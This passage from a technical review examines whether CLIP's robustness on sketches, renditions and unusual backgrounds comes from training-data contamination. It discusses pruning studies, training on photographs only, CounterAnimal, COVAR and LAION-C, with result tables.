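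Neither effect can be large if a near-copy helps only with the test image it resembles. If CLIP had memorized all 1,553 sketches and would otherwise have misclassified every one, its accuracy would be 3.1 points too high. But CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, 22 points more than a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. For an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy, getting every duplicated validation image right would add only about 0.6 points. The 2.67% may also be too high. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that a search with manual review of the candidates found 269 validation images (0.54%) with a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing them hardly changed the accuracy of the models tested.

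Earlier checks on CLIP had similar results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a median overlap of 2.2% between OpenAI's private training data and 35 test datasets. The largest accuracy gain it detected from overlap was 0.6%. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) used image hashing, which compares short codes computed from images, and flagged 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R as duplicates of LAION images. Some of these were false alarms, mostly images with plain backgrounds. Removing the flagged images from the test sets changed a large CLIP model's accuracy from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R.

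These checks remove images from the test set but not from the training data, so they would miss any help that a near-copy gives with other, similar sketches. Such help is plausible because CLIP's accuracy rises with the similarity between a sketch and its closest LAION image, from 35% for the least similar sketches to 69% for those with duplicates. That pattern could also arise because objects that people draw often, and in a standard way, are easier to recognize. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to change the training data to find out which images matter.

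### A similarity limit for each test image

Their five-step method makes LAION no more similar to a test set than ImageNet is. They measure how similar two images are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP encodings, which is usually high when the images share both content and style.

1. **Remove repetition within LAION.** Dropping images that are nearly the same as other LAION images leaves about 200 million, called LAION-200M. This makes training cheaper and costs CLIP less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch.
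2. **Add ImageNet's training images.** Each gets the caption "a photo of a" followed by its class name.
3. **Set the limits.** For each test image, the limit is its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image.
4. **Prune.** The team removes any LAION image whose similarity to a test image exceeds that test image's limit. Exceeding the limit for one test image is enough.
5. **Retrain.** They train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

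Suppose the test image is a sketch of a goldfish, and the closest ImageNet image is a goldfish photograph with a similarity of 0.60. LAION contains the same sketch (0.98), a different goldfish drawing (0.75) and a drawing of a shark (0.55). The procedure removes both goldfish drawings and keeps the shark. Afterward, the closest training image for every test image is the one from ImageNet. The team calls the set of similarities between test images and their closest training images the "similarity gap", and the pruned dataset has the same gap as ImageNet.

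The pruning was much stricter than removing near-copies. Only 1,553 test sketches had a near-copy in LAION, but pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 160 for every sketch in the test set.

### What the retrained models scored

All the CLIP models in the table use the same small vision transformer.

| Training data | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
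|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 0 | 62.12 | 54.16 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 44.80 |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.66 | 59.70 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Same, pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.34 | 59.52 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Same, pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.71 | 59.60 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
| Same, pruned for six test sets | 12.4 | 68.05 | 58.61 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |
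| ImageNet only (ResNet-101) | 0 | 77.21 | 65.56 | 27.58 | 39.81 | 36.63 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowers accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowers accuracy on renditions by 3.4. Pruning for all six test sets at once (the four OOD sets in the table, ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-A) lowers accuracy by 6.1 points on sketches and 5.0 on renditions. Repeating the experiment without ImageNet's images gave similar drops.

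Differences of about a point are probably noise. ObjectNet accuracy varied from 43.7% to 45.3% across the runs, even when pruning removed only about 0.1% of the data. The drops on sketches and renditions are much larger than that. The smaller dataset can't be the reason for them, because CLIP scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch when trained without the half of LAION-200M least similar to the sketches, slightly more than with all of LAION-200M. Images similar to the test set therefore affect accuracy far out of proportion to their number.

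Near-copies of the test images account for only about a seventh of CLIP's advantage, as measured by effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP retrained without them has 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet, and the accuracy trend of Fang and colleagues predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model at that level. The retrained model scores 44.78%, so its effective robustness is about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the near-copies were removed.

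Near-copies explain almost none of CLIP's advantage on photographs. Neither training set contains near-copies of ObjectNet images, and pruning CLIP's training data for ObjectNet changed its accuracy on that test set by 0.3 points, leaving it 7 points above the ResNet-101.

### Is 14% a fair prediction?

The 14% figure comes from a single-reference evaluation, which Shi and colleagues criticize for models with different training data. The criticism is weaker here because the pruned CLIP model also trained on ImageNet's images. Adding those images to LAION-200M raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet but only 1.6 on sketches, as expected if they gave CLIP part of the advantage that ordinary classifiers have on ImageNet.

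CLIP probably still lacks most of that advantage, because ImageNet supplies only about 0.6% of its training images. Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a different network on ImageNet alone, using the same kind of captions, and it reached 76.6% on ImageNet, 8 points more than the pruned model. Results on ImageNet-V2 also suggest this. Measured against the 2021 trend line by Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is 5.0 points for the model trained on LAION-200M alone and 3.9 with ImageNet's images added. For OpenAI's CLIP, it fell to 0.3 after the last layer was trained on ImageNet.

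Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't correct for the remaining mismatch, but their scores allow a rough estimate of the correction. If the mismatch explains the pruned model's whole gain on ImageNet-V2, the model's ImageNet accuracy would have to be 72.1% instead of 68.3% to put it on the trend. If the trend for sketches has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, this raises the accuracy it predicts on sketches from 14% to about 16%. The larger mismatch estimated earlier from LAIONet, 0.38 logits, would raise it to 19%.

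The predicted 14% may also be too low. *LCA-on-the-Line* reports that a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet scored 20.2% on the sketches, which suggests a prediction of about 19% for the pruned model. Combining this 19% with the larger mismatch gives a prediction of 25% to 26%, and an effective robustness of about 19 points.

So the reference set might account for a third of the 31 points, but probably not for most of them. The raw scores support this without any trend line. The CLIP model retrained without near-copies of ImageNet-Sketch images is 9 points less accurate than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 17 points more accurate on sketches. The one retrained without near-copies of ImageNet-R images is 30 points more accurate than the ResNet-101 on renditions. Adding a second reference set drawn from LAION might still remove the gain, as it did for the models Shi and colleagues trained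 on a mix of ImageNet and LAION, but that set would also contain drawings.

### The sketches that remained

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its training data to learn features that generalize better. Scale alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Taori and colleagues found that changing how much of the same data models train on moves them along the trend, not off it. Diversity is more plausible, but it could simply mean that the training data includes many kinds of drawings.

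The pruning leaves many sketches in the training data. A sketch of one object can stay when the test image is a sketch of another, like the shark in the example. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured performance on an unfamiliar style. To remove every sketch, they would have needed a nearly perfect sketch classifier and a decision about borderline cases, such as tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, estimates that renditions still make up at least 6.4% of the dataset pruned for all six test sets, and tests CLIP models trained only on photographs.

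The limits also control only how close the closest training image is, not how many others are nearly as close. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million LAION images were still within 10% of the limit for at least one test sketch, almost 70 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet. The team expects these images just beyond the limit to strongly affect CLIP's performance. This is a serious weakness in the comparison with ImageNet models, because a model may learn as much from many fairly similar drawings as from one very similar drawing.

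The similarity measure is also uncertain, because it comes from a CLIP model and may miss some images that people would consider close. The team compared it with the measure from a larger CLIP model, and the two ranked test images by similarity to ImageNet in much the same order (a correlation of 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.90 for ImageNet-R). But two CLIP models may well miss the same images, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the measure is reliable.

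The experiment is good evidence that sample contamination isn't the main source of CLIP's gain on sketches. It provides much less evidence about domain contamination, where the training data contains other images in the style of the test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP can combine what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognize a sketch of a dog. Even if this ability, called compositional generalization, explained the whole gain, it would be more modest than recognizing dogs in a style CLIP had never seen.

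*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with controlled training sets, CLIP needed a variety of training domains to handle either a new domain or a new pairing of domain and class. It sometimes did worse on new pairings than on entirely new domains, so training on sketches of other objects doesn't guarantee that CLIP will recognize a sketch of a dog.

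## CLIP retrained on photographs only

Removing near-copies of the test images left millions of drawings and paintings in CLIP's training data, so the earlier experiment couldn't show how CLIP handles renditions when it has seen hardly any. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION's images by style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP on photographs alone, and measured how much of its accuracy on renditions remained.

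The experiment concerns domain contamination, not copied test images. If the test image is a sketch of a goldfish, a search for near-copies would miss a pencil drawing of a lighthouse in the training data. That drawing contains no information about goldfish, but from enough drawings like it, a model can learn to recognize objects by their outlines, without color or texture.

### Sorting LAION by style

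In the near-copy study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove a whole style, because they saw no reliable way to sort the images. The later project addressed this by adding a third category for borderline images and discarding every image that its classifiers labeled with low confidence.

The team started from LAION-200M, the deduplicated version of LAION-400M. One of the researchers labeled 19,000 of its images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Images that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as photographs, even if they were blurry, watermarked or high-quality computer renderings. Images with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. The ambiguous category included collages, images that were mostly text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back.

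The annotator started from a rough classifier's guesses, labeled 750 to 1,000 images an hour, and then went over the labels again. Two other members of the team relabeled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. That is good agreement for such a vague boundary, although all three annotators were co-authors of the paper.

The team used 13,000 of the labels to train classifiers and the other 6,000 to tune and test them. It chose a fine-tuned CLIP model to detect photographs. For renditions, it chose the type of classifier that Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry had used to find out-of-support images. It then raised each classifier's confidence cutoff until 98% of the images it accepted from the tuning set had the right label. At these high cutoffs, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions.

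The result was two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. The other 127 million images, almost two-thirds of LAION-200M, are in neither dataset.

### How many renditions each training set contains

The same classifiers give the ranges in the table for the make-up of each training set. The lower figures come from the strict cutoffs and the higher ones from the default cutoffs.

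| Training set | Images (millions) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 | 28.4 to 60.7 | 7.9 to 13.9 |
| LAION-200M, pruned of near-copies for six test sets | 187.5 | 29.6 to 63.0 | 6.4 to 11.8 |
| ImageNet's training set | 1.3 | 36.0 to 89.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

By the strict count, LAION-200M contains about 16 million renditions and ImageNet about 5,000. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore reasonable tests of an unfamiliar style for ImageNet classifiers but not for CLIP.

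Even the higher figure for LAION may be too low. The annotator labeled 4,978 of the 19,000 LAION images, or 26%, as renditions. If the 19,000 were a random sample, as the paper describes them, LAION has about twice as many renditions as the default cutoffs suggest. The classifiers probably undercount because an image counts as a rendition only if both agree.

The middle row of the table is Mayilvahanan and colleagues' response to the near-copy study. By the strict count, they found that pruning for all six test sets had removed 3.75 million renditions and left 12 million, while pruning for ImageNet-Sketch alone had left 13.3 million. They argue that the renditions left in may be why CLIP still did so well on sketches. The count makes this plausible, but only retraining could show how much the renditions matter.

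### What CLIP scores without renditions

The team used the same small vision transformer as in the near-copy study and trained it from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. It compared LAION-Natural with a random sample of LAION-200M and with mixtures in which 13 or 16 million renditions replaced the same number of photographs.

The team also cleaned the test sets, which contain some photographs despite their names. It labeled 1,000 images from ImageNet-R by hand and found 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous images. In ImageNet-Sketch, 49 of 1,000 images were photographs. Cleaning with the strict cutoffs left 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R and 34,564 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch.

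The table gives average accuracy over five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions, including those from DomainNet.

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs, cleaned (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) | Photographs, original (%) | Renditions, original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 40.7 |
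| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 41.5 |

CLIP trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on the cleaned renditions as CLIP trained on a random sample, even though it is 2.7 points more accurate on the cleaned photographs. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raises its accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowers its accuracy on photographs by less than a point.

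This comparison is some of the best evidence on where CLIP's skill with renditions comes from, because it doesn't depend on an accuracy trend. The models have the same architecture, were trained on the same number of LAION images, and do about equally well on photographs. A mismatched reference set can't explain the 22-point difference in their raw accuracy on renditions.

LAION-Natural lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, but the missing ambiguous images are unlikely to have caused the drop. The mixtures lack them too, and CLIP does slightly better on renditions when trained on the mixtures than when trained on the random sample.

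The random sample nearly matches the mixture with 13 million renditions, which is a little surprising because the classifiers counted only 4.5 to 7.9 million in it. Ambiguous images that are partly drawings may have helped, as the team expects. Or the random sample may contain more renditions than the classifiers found. At the 26% rate from the hand labels, it would have about 15 million.

### Training sets from 4 to 57 million images

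The team repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. For each size, it divided the accuracy of CLIP trained on photographs by that of CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. On the cleaned photographic test sets, this ratio was around 1 or higher. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, it was about 0.4. Training on more photographs made CLIP more accurate on renditions, but the ratio hardly changed.

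The researchers conjecture that the ratio would stay the same with even more data. That is doubtful for models as accurate as OpenAI's best, because a constant ratio means the disadvantage on the logit scale grows with accuracy. Suppose the ratio is 0.4. If CLIP trained on a random sample scores 20%, CLIP trained on photographs scores 8%, a difference of 1.1 logits. If CLIP trained on a random sample scores 90%, CLIP trained on photographs scores 36%, a difference of 2.8 logits. The ratio will probably rise as accuracy approaches its maximum, even if renditions remain just as important.

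Photographs still help models learn about renditions. Models whose training sets had more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mixtures with a ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1 gave the best overall results.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far in their abstract when they claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". On their project page, they write that CLIP's performance on unusual styles is "significantly influenced" by such images in its training set, which fits the results better.

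### The disagreement with the near-copy study

The paper's measurements are compatible with those of the near-copy study, although it presents its result as a direct challenge to that study. Removing near-copies lowered CLIP's score on sketches by about 6 points, and removing nearly all renditions lowered it far more. The earlier finding that near-copies aren't the main source of CLIP's skill still holds.

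These results challenge the near-copy study's explanation that CLIP's robustness comes from the scale and diversity of its training data. Scale without renditions was not enough, at least up to 57 million images. Diversity remains a good explanation if it means a variety of styles, but a wide variety of photographs doesn't have the same effect.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* helps reconcile the two studies. Its experiments used much smaller training sets, with base collections of roughly half a million to 10 million images, and controlled which styles and objects each training set contained. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

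| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, but no added sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside the test | 36.9 |
| Photographs and other styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Sketches of unrelated objects and images in other styles together account for 17.4 of the 24.8 points between the first and last rows. Pruning near-copies from LAION left both in the training data, which would explain why CLIP kept most of its accuracy. The paper proposes this explanation but says more analysis is needed to rule out other factors. The comparison is also inexact, because the pruning removed only the sketches most similar to a test image and could leave other sketches of the same object.

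The choice of sketches matters too. When the training data instead included sketches of some of the classes CLIP could give as answers, accuracy on the remaining classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no added sketches. CLIP may have learned that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen sketched. Transfer to quick doodles failed almost completely. CLIP reached 50.7% on classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% on the others. Training on many styles evidently helps only when those styles have enough in common with the new one.

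### Limits of the photographs-only experiment

Errors in the sorting could bias the result in either direction. About 5% of the hand-labeled test images that the photograph classifier accepted were not photographs. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain almost 3 million images that aren't clear photographs. The true number is probably lower, because photographs make up a larger share of LAION than of the test images. Any renditions wrongly kept in LAION-Natural would raise CLIP's score, so the experiment would understate how much CLIP depends on renditions.

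The strict cutoff, on the other hand, may exaggerate the dependence on renditions. It excluded more than half of the real photographs, presumably the less typical ones, and photographs that look a little like drawings may be the most useful for learning about drawings. Training on all of LAION's photographs might therefore give a better score than 17.8%. The same strict selection kept only the clearest renditions in the cleaned test sets. The gap is smaller on the original test sets, 18.7 points instead of 21.8, partly because those sets contain some photographs, but it is large on both.

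The team didn't control which objects appear in each dataset. An object that people mostly draw will be rare in LAION-Natural, so training CLIP on that dataset will include few examples of the object in any style. This rarity is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because accuracy on photographs of the test classes didn't fall in the same way.

All the CLIP models had the same small architecture. The team relies on earlier findings, including those of Fang and colleagues, that models with the same training data have similar effective robustness whatever their architecture. These findings reasonably support extending the results to other networks of similar size, but give weaker support for extending them to much larger models trained on billions of images.

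The experiment also covers only one pair of domains, photographs and renditions, which are relatively easy to tell apart. A similar test for ObjectNet would require removing every image with an unusual viewpoint or background, which would be much harder.

### The gain on photographs stays

To measure effective robustness, the team plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet's validation set against its accuracy on the shifted sets. One plot showed average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and another showed average accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The baseline was a line through ResNet-50 classifiers trained on parts of ImageNet. ImageNet's few renditions don't seem to affect this baseline, since classifiers trained only on its photographs did about as well as those trained on random samples of ImageNet of the same size.

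CLIP loses most of its gain on renditions when it trains on LAION-Natural. It ends up much closer to the ImageNet line than CLIP trained on LAION-Rendition, while CLIP trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions roughly matches ordinary LAION models. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, all the CLIP models have similar effective robustness, so renditions in the training data don't explain CLIP's gain there.

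A mismatched reference set could still explain the gain on photographs. The plots use only ImageNet as the reference, and removing drawings from LAION doesn't make its photographs more like ImageNet's. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural has the same disadvantage on ImageNet as other LAION models, so the gain would persist even if the mismatch caused all of it. When Shi and colleagues added a LAION reference set, the LAION models lost nearly all of their lead on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

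Another problem is that ImageNet-A's makers chose images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the baseline models here are ResNet-50s. Almost any other kind of model will look better by comparison, which inflates the average over the three photographic sets.

Researchers could help settle the question by holding out some of LAION-Natural's photographs, labeling them from their captions and using them as the second reference set. This set would contain hardly any drawings, so it would avoid most of the over-control problem with the original LAION test set. If CLIP's gain on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet also disappeared under this evaluation, a mismatch between two collections of photographs would be enough to explain the gain.

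The models trained on LAION-Natural would also be a useful test of the plane that Shi and colleagues fitted. They are about as accurate on photographs as models trained on random LAION samples, so a plane based on two photographic reference sets should predict similar accuracy on renditions for both groups. But the models trained on random samples are about twice as accurate on renditions, so the plane couldn't be right for both.

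## Test sets built against CLIP's own training data

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when researchers trained it only on photographs. Testing an existing CLIP model on images that are rare in its training data takes less compute. The usual OOD test sets aren't suited to this, because their makers chose images that would be unusual for models trained on ImageNet.

Two newer test sets are meant to differ from CLIP's training data as well. CounterAnimal shows animals in unusual surroundings, and LAION-C consists of photographs with artificial distortions.

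### Polar bears on grass

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set for checking whether CLIP relies on spurious features. These features often appear with a class in the training data without being part of it, as snow does with polar bears. Wang, Lin and colleagues built it in four steps.

1. **Collect photographs.** They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
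2. **Remove bad ones.** They discarded photographs that showed the wrong animal or several kinds of animal, had damaged pixels, or showed too little of the animal.
3. **Label the backgrounds.** They sorted the rest by hand into 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. **Choose two backgrounds per animal.** They ran a small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group and the one with the lowest its "hard" group.

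The resulting test set has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The small CLIP model recognizes 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy falls from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table gives averages over all 45 classes for some of the models tested. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are web collections filtered for quality.

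| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
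| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

CLIP models lose less accuracy when they are larger or trained on filtered data. Adding more data of the same kind helps little. A ViT-B/16 loses 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large.

Wang and colleagues also plotted hard accuracy against easy accuracy, using the easy photographs as the reference set. In this plot the ImageNet models lie above CLIP's trend, the opposite of the usual result. For example, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 in the table and a CLIP model with the same type of network, trained on the filtered collection DFN-2B, both score 85.0% on the easy photographs. On the hard ones, the ImageNet model scores 75.0% and the CLIP model 70.6%.

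### Why would CLIP do worse?

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that animals tend to appear against particular backgrounds in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds among the 100 best matches. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. This is fair evidence that CLIP does better on backgrounds it has seen more often. But the count covers only LAION, and most of ImageNet's polar bears are presumably on snow too, so the count doesn't explain why ImageNet models do better than CLIP.

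They also prove that a simplified, linear version of CLIP will rely on the background if nearly all the training images of a class share it and it is prominent enough. To test this in real networks, they fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, where most images of each kind had the same background color, and then changed the colors. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 0.8% for a CLIP model fine-tuned with captions, and from 94.4% to 5.3% for the same network fine-tuned with class labels.

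Training on captions evidently doesn't protect against a bias this strong, as the results of Fang and colleagues would suggest. But training on class labels didn't either, so the experiment can't explain why CLIP would be less robust than ImageNet classifiers. The remaining possible explanations are the training data and the way the team chose the photographs.

### Choosing photographs by a model's errors

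Selecting images by one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage, even if it has no particular weakness. Suppose a model recognizes an animal 60% of the time on any background, and there are five backgrounds with 130 photographs each. By chance alone, its accuracy on the best background will be about 10 points higher than on the worst. A second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's would on average have no gap between the same two groups, so it would look more robust. Models with similar training data tend to make similar errors, so the disadvantage can extend to other models trained on data like the first model's.

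ImageNet-A has this problem in reverse, because its makers selected images that an ImageNet model misclassified. CounterAnimal's selection is milder because it keeps or drops whole groups of photographs rather than single ones. But it affects both axes of the plot, because the small CLIP model's chance gains on the easy group raise the accuracy that the trend predicts for it on the hard group.

Wang and colleagues defend their method by showing that the drop also appears in CLIP models with other networks and training data. But ImageNet models lose accuracy too. ResNet-50 drops by 15.4 points, about the same as the 15.1 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. This suggests that the hard photographs are harder for nearly every model and don't expose a weakness specific to CLIP.

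They also repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model. On the resulting test set, CounterAnimal-I, CLIP looks more robust than the ImageNet models. They take this as a sign that each family has learned its own spurious features and that the procedure finds them. But the selecting model's family would also do worse if the procedure mostly found that family's errors, whatever their cause.

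The table uses the published scores to compare the versions more closely. For each version, it gives the average effective robustness of the same 28 CLIP models, measured against a line fitted on the logit scale to the 15 ImageNet models, with easy accuracy as the reference. In the middle row, CLIP compares each image with class descriptions averaged over OpenAI's 80 prompts instead of the single prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name.

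| Test set | Selecting model | CLIP's prompts | Average effective robustness of CLIP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | One | −2.5 |
| CounterAnimal | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 80 | 0.0 |
| CounterAnimal-I | ResNet-50, ImageNet | One | +7.4 |

CLIP's disadvantage on CounterAnimal is small, and a few models account for much of it. The selecting model is 9.9 points below the line, and the four other CLIP models with the same type of network are 4 to 6 points below it. The remaining 23 CLIP models average only 1.7 points below it. An ImageNet model with the selecting model's type of network is within a point of the line, so the type of network alone doesn't explain the gap.

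Changing the prompts nearly eliminates the CLIP models' average disadvantage, even with the same photographs and models. The selecting model's drop shrinks from 30.2 points to 23.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure overfitted to the prompt, but maintain that ImageNet models generally still have smaller drops. With the 80 prompts, however, the average drop is 14.1 points for the CLIP models and 14.0 for the ImageNet models.

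CLIP gains more on CounterAnimal-I than it loses on CounterAnimal. This suggests that it handles unusual backgrounds at least as well as ImageNet models do, but the evidence is weak because the two selections may not be equally strong. A fairer test set would choose backgrounds by how rare they are in both ImageNet and LAION, without using any model's errors.

### Is the background to blame?

Even if the hard photographs are harder for CLIP, the background may not be the reason. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the background. They used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in an image, to cut out the animal. They made everything else gray and enlarged the cutout to the size of the original image. If the background caused the whole gap between easy and hard photographs, the gap should disappear.

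For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. For two stronger CLIP models, trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-5B, it stayed at about 10 and 6 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor but that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify.

The method makes several cutouts from each photograph and picks the one to which CLIP gives the highest probability of the correct class. It could therefore pick a piece of background that reveals the class, but this seems to be rare. On another dataset, where the true outlines were available, only 5 of 100 sampled choices missed the animal. Choosing the cutout without using the correct class left a gap of 8.8 points on CounterAnimal, almost the same as before.

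The background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared, because enlarging the cutouts also makes the animals appear more similar in size. The surroundings may still contribute to the 8.5 points that remain, because a gray background doesn't restore legs hidden by grass or water. If ImageNet models kept their small lead over CLIP on the same cutouts, reliance on backgrounds couldn't be the reason for it.

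*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines individual errors instead. Its method groups similar parts of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP, and measures how much the match between the image and the class name weakens. If the parts that matter most for a wrong answer lie in the background, the error counts as background-driven.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background-driven share of these errors was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. About 60% of the errors were confusions between classes that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint, scale and pose. For instance, the easy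 and hard flamingos tend to have different poses, probably because one group stands in water and the other is photographed against the sky.

This method probably underestimates the role of backgrounds. It detects when a background suggests the wrong class, but misses errors caused by the lack of a background that would have suggested the right one. For example, if CLIP relies on snow to recognize a polar bear, then in a photograph without snow it may use only the animal's features and still predict another kind of bear. The method would attribute that error to the animal, although the missing snow caused it. Removing the background is a better test because it also removes helpful backgrounds from the easy photographs. This test attributes up to 43% of the gap to backgrounds for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, compared with about 10% by counting errors for the ViT-B/16.

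To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a set of 396,000 edited images. They took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings. They then varied the object's size, viewpoint and orientation, among other things. Changing only the background lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, but by almost nothing for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds caused 15.6% of its errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. They mattered most when the object was small, and caused between 28% and 51% of the errors of the 18 CLIP variants tested.

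COVAR's photographs weren't chosen by a model's errors, so it is better evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds to some extent. Flaws in the edited images may also cause part of the drop. The study covers only CLIP and similar models, so it can't show whether ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds less. Testing ImageNet classifiers on COVAR wouldn't be entirely fair either, because its objects come from ImageNet.

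### Distortions that the web hardly contains

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses distorted versions of ordinary photographs instead of rare ones. An older test set, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts to ImageNet's validation images. These distortions were new to models trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurry and badly compressed photographs, and the team easily found similar images in LAION.

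LAION-C uses six much stranger distortions, each at five levels of intensity. It groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 images in each broad class. Applying every distortion to each image at every level gives about 131,000 distorted images. The table describes the distortions and shows the accuracy of a large CLIP-trained model before and after fine-tuning on about 336,000 other ImageNet images with the same distortions.

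| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar color | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and color channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
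| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | Leaves it unchanged | 99.8 | 99.2 |

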